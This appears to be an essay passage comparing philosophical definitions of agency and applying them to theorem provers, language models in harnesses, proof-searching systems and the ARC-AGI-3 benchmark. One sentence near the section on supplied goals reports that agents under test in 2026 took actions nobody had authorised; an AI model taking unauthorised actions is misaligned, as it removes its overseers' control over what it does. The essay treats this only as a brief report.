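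A thermostat fails this test because it carries on as before if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that when engineers train a system by reward and then freeze it, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't.

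Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, instead judges whether a system is an agent by how it learned. He compares an image classifier with a program that learned to play Atari games. The classifier's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and during training it is told the right label each time. The game player's moves change what appears on the screen, and its only feedback is the score. It therefore has to learn that a move which earns nothing now can lead to points later. For Butlin, an agent is a system whose outputs result from this kind of learning.

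Butlin's definition excludes a robot that someone programmed to take the shortest route through a maze, because the robot learned nothing. It includes the game player even after engineers freeze it, because past learning still explains its moves. Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same machine. Butlin also says that a copy trained to imitate the game player's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically. That distinction is reasonable for explaining why a system acts as it does, but much less useful for predicting what it will do next, since the original and the copy would behave the same way.

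Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, published in 2009, ask for the most. An agent must meet three conditions:

- Individuality: it marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and they think that people usually count a robot as one thing for similar reasons.
- Asymmetry: it is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. A gliding bird plausibly qualifies, although the wind does most of the work, because the bird steers.
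- Normativity: it regulates what it does by norms of its own.

A primitive cell that pumps ions out through its membrane can meet all three conditions, because the pumping helps keep the cell in existence. The definition doesn't require life as such. A rough test is what happens to the system when it fails. A cell may burst if it stops pumping, but when a theorem prover fails, it prints an error message and its owners keep it running.

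### Applying the tests

In this table, the theorem prover is a program with hand-written rules that looks for a proof by trying steps and comparing the results.

| Test | Calculator | Theorem prover | Language model answering once | Same model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable as a goal-seeker | No | Yes, within a proof | To some degree | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No | Only within a proof | Probably not | Yes, if it can detect the change |
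| Learned from the outcomes of its own outputs | No | No | Depends on its training | Usually, and more clearly if it has a memory |
| Maintains itself by its own norms | No | No | No | No |

The prover is an agent only within the narrow task of constructing proofs. The description "It is trying to get rid of this term" may predict its next step well, and if someone removes one of its rules, it will search for another way to complete the proof. But effects outside that task don't change its output, so it would print exactly the same proof even if printing it set off the fire alarm.

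The language model that answers once is the hardest case because each of the first three definitions is complicated to apply to it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that an idealised language model can represent the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text. If a model writes a persuasive letter from someone selling a car, the goal that best predicts its next sentence may be the imagined seller's, so a good prediction doesn't establish that the model itself has that goal.

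The test of changed effects is also hard to apply here. The model's weights are frozen, but if someone tells it that two light switches have swapped places, it will recommend the other one, which looks like adaptation. However, Kenton and colleagues add that a real decision stops responding to such changes once the output can no longer affect anything. If the model still names the correct switch after being told that nobody will read its answer or touch the switches, it is reporting a fact rather than trying to light the lamp.

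On learning from outcomes, Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their next input. In training by reward, however, each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next one, and the reward depends on the whole answer. Sorbonne Université's teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report that by 2024 he was willing to count chatbots trained this way as agents, with the reservation that the training covers single replies and not whole conversations.

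Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model isn't an agent under the fourth definition because it isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and isn't the sustained source of its interactions. A harness that runs the model all day might partly fix the third problem, but it wouldn't change the other two.

### A program that lists every proof

If skill at mathematics entailed agency, nobody could build a system that had the skill without the agency. But here is one:

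```
for length = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for every string of that length, in alphabetical order
        if the checker accepts the string as a proof
            print the theorem it proves
```

A program can generate every finite string of characters, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof in a given formal system. Every proof is a finite string, so with unlimited time the program would prove every theorem that the system's rules allow, including any that no human will ever prove. It does not assess which theorems are worth proving or whether one approach is going better than another.

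The program fails all four tests. Saying that it "wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis" doesn't help predict what it will try next, because it always tries the next string in alphabetical order. It would continue in that order whatever effects its proofs had. It has learned nothing, and it does nothing to maintain itself. So the range of theorems a system can prove doesn't logically imply that it is an agent.

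The counterexample depends on unlimited time, though. If a theorem's shortest proof is 50 characters long, in a language with 100 different characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 10⁸² seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer, at about 17 million lines. In any period that matters to people, the program would be very bad at proving theorems. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim about logic, but not a claim about machines that someone could actually build.

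### What hard proofs demand

That second claim is much stronger. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving a problem takes more than understanding the goal, because the solver must also find plans and sub-goals and start on them. On this view, agency is a core part of how a system becomes more intelligent, not a separate feature that engineers add. A mathematician trying to prove a hard theorem does have to work this way. She guesses that a certain lemma would help, tries to prove it, finds a counterexample, weakens the lemma and tries again.

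*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* quotes a related argument that such a reasoner can't simply follow instructions, because reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out the full plan in advance. Something has to keep steering towards the result as surprises come up, and on this argument that steering goes together with wanting. Mathematics is more stable than laboratory work, since the theorem doesn't change while someone works on it. But a reasoner still meets many surprises, because it doesn't know beforehand which of its lemmas are true.

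Training by reward can produce this behaviour without anyone asking for it. Suppose that two of a model's eight attempts at a theorem succeed, which under the method of Huan and colleagues gives each success a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Suppose also that four of the attempts began by proving a certain lemma, and that both successes were among those four. The average weights are then:

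$$\text{lemma first: }\ \frac{2(1.73)+2(-0.58)}{4}\approx +0.58\qquad\qquad \text{no lemma: }\ \frac{4(-0.58)}{4}=-0.58$$

Training that rewards only finished proofs still makes a model more likely to start with a lemma that leads to one. An older method works similarly, by averaging the total reward that followed each action, and Butlin accepts that this method is enough for agency.

This is a good reason to expect some agency in any real machine that outperforms every human at mathematics, but only agency aimed at finishing proofs. It gives no reason to think that the machine pursues anything else, or would pay attention to the fire alarm. One reply in the discussion of long tasks is that a system can achieve long-run goals without its core components wanting to. Companies seem to do this, as do agents built around language models, and I find the reply hard to dismiss on present evidence.

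Definitions of agency also differ on whether planning is enough. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it plans with a model of the world that its programmer supplied, because it has learned nothing for itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to model what one's actions would lead to, which such a program seems to have. This broader definition is probably the better one for someone worried about what a machine might do, since a plan can be just as effective when the knowledge behind it came from a programmer.

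### Turning a reasoner into an agent

Suppose the mathematical machine can derive statements of the form "action A brings about G", but does nothing with them. Its owners can change that with a few lines of code:

```
goal = "the lamp is on"
repeat:
    facts = what the sensors report
    if the goal is among the facts: stop
    ask the reasoner which action brings about the goal, given the facts
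    carry out that action
```

With a robot arm and an unplugged lamp, the program might run like this:

| Turn | Sensors report | Reasoner derives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp off, switch off | Pressing the switch lights the lamp | The arm presses it, but the lamp stays dark |
| 2 | Lamp off, switch on, plug on the floor | Putting the plug in lights the lamp | The arm plugs it in and the lamp lights |
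| 3 | Lamp on | Nothing | The program stops |

The goal gives the reasoner a reason to choose between actions. Without it, the reasoner can derive that pressing the switch lights the lamp and that pulling out the plug keeps it dark, but it has no reason to do either. The loop lets the reasoner act on its conclusions and observe the results, so it can correct a wrong conclusion on the next turn. Neither the goal nor the loop changes the reasoner's skill at mathematics.

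We can now predict the system's behaviour well by saying that it wants the lamp on. If someone rewires the room so that a different switch works the lamp, and the sensors pick this up, the arm will press that switch. The system therefore passes both Dennett's test and the test from Kenton and colleagues. The loop alone doesn't meet Butlin's criterion, because it keeps no record of what worked, so tomorrow the arm will press the switch of the unplugged lamp again.

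Slides from Sorbonne Université describe a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a file of memories and a list of goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. According to the slides, Butlin counts these characters as agents because memory and reflection let them learn which outputs help. But their designers fixed the goals, and the characters reflected on their memories but not on their goals. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have its own norms, and the characters fall well short of that.

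Engineers use much the same recipe for real systems. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) models an agent as a language model together with the information it receives and the tools it can use. At each step *t* it picks an action by a rule like this:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid G,\;T,\;C_{t-1})$$

Here *G* is the goal, *T* the available tools and *C* the information so far. However good the rule π is, it takes *G* as an input.

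People sometimes supply more than the goal. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) prints the instructions for a model that plays a game of scientific discovery, which are to complete the assigned task with one action per turn and to change strategy if the last action failed. Someone who watched the game without seeing these instructions might admire the model's resilience, which came partly from a person's instruction to change strategy after a failure.

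Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely use the word "agent" for whatever their training produces. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that this assumes the policies are agents without showing it, and recommends the neutral word "policy" instead.

None of this makes a supplied goal harmless: in 2026, developers reported that agents under test had taken actions nobody had authorised.

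### Games without instructions

The lamp program is given its goal. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar games where it has to discover the goal by acting and watching what happens. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game, and that the best AI model at the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

Models had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad eight months earlier. Their excellent mathematical reasoning evidently did not give them the ability to work out what to do in a simple new world, which fits the uneven abilities common among AI systems. The gap then closed quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. Companies were improving many things at once, so we can't conclude that better mathematical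 reasoning caused the rise.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports two scores that Astra got on the same day. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in front of the model. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

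A harness can't play without a model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is too simple. A person also does better at a long puzzle with a notebook, but nobody gives the notebook all the credit. Testers could measure the harness's contribution by putting a weaker model into it. If the weaker model also scored near 100%, the harness would account for most of the score. If it still scored close to zero, the harness would mainly be letting Astra use an ability it already had.

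Even then, it might be unclear whether the agent is the model or the whole system. The two are easy to tell apart in a program studied by *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026). The program explores a business database by changing a record and checking what else changes. If it edits the quantity of an item and the total changes too, it writes a rule linking them. The program stores everything it learns in its list of rules, and the language model inside it never changes. By Butlin's standard, this learning belongs to the whole program.

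Kenton and colleagues show that the same system can correctly be described as one agent or as two. Their example has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, these are separate agents, since the actor acts on the critic's estimates and the critic tries to make those estimates accurate. A coarser description treats the whole system as one agent pursuing reward. It would be a mistake to treat the critic as the only agent, because that would imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when as a whole it is.

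The same mistake is possible with a language model. Someone who examines the model alone may find that it only answers questions, and miss what the model, the memory and the loop do together. A buyer who plans to build a new harness should care most about Astra's 62.7%. Someone who has to deal with the finished product should judge it with its own harness switched on.

### Many agents and one theorem

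The long proof searches of 2026 involved a lot of the kind of planning that *Agency in Humans and AI* describes. But in OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes result, people chose the problem, and after the Euler result they decided to move more copies of the model onto it. That decision was perhaps the most important change of strategy in the search.

The copies also had no obvious common goal, since some groups were looking for a proof and others for a disproof. Each group may have been pursuing a goal, but the purpose that united them, to settle the question either way, came from the researchers who had divided up the work. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that pursuing goals isn't sufficient for agency without some unity of purpose. By that standard, a single copy or group is a better candidate for an agent than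 the whole swarm.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual. They would therefore question the search for a single candidate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits their view, since Alpöge's part is hard to separate from Claude's. Readers can't tell from the finished proof which of them was directing the work at any point. A full log of the conversation would be better evidence, because it would record who proposed each change of direction and how the other responded.
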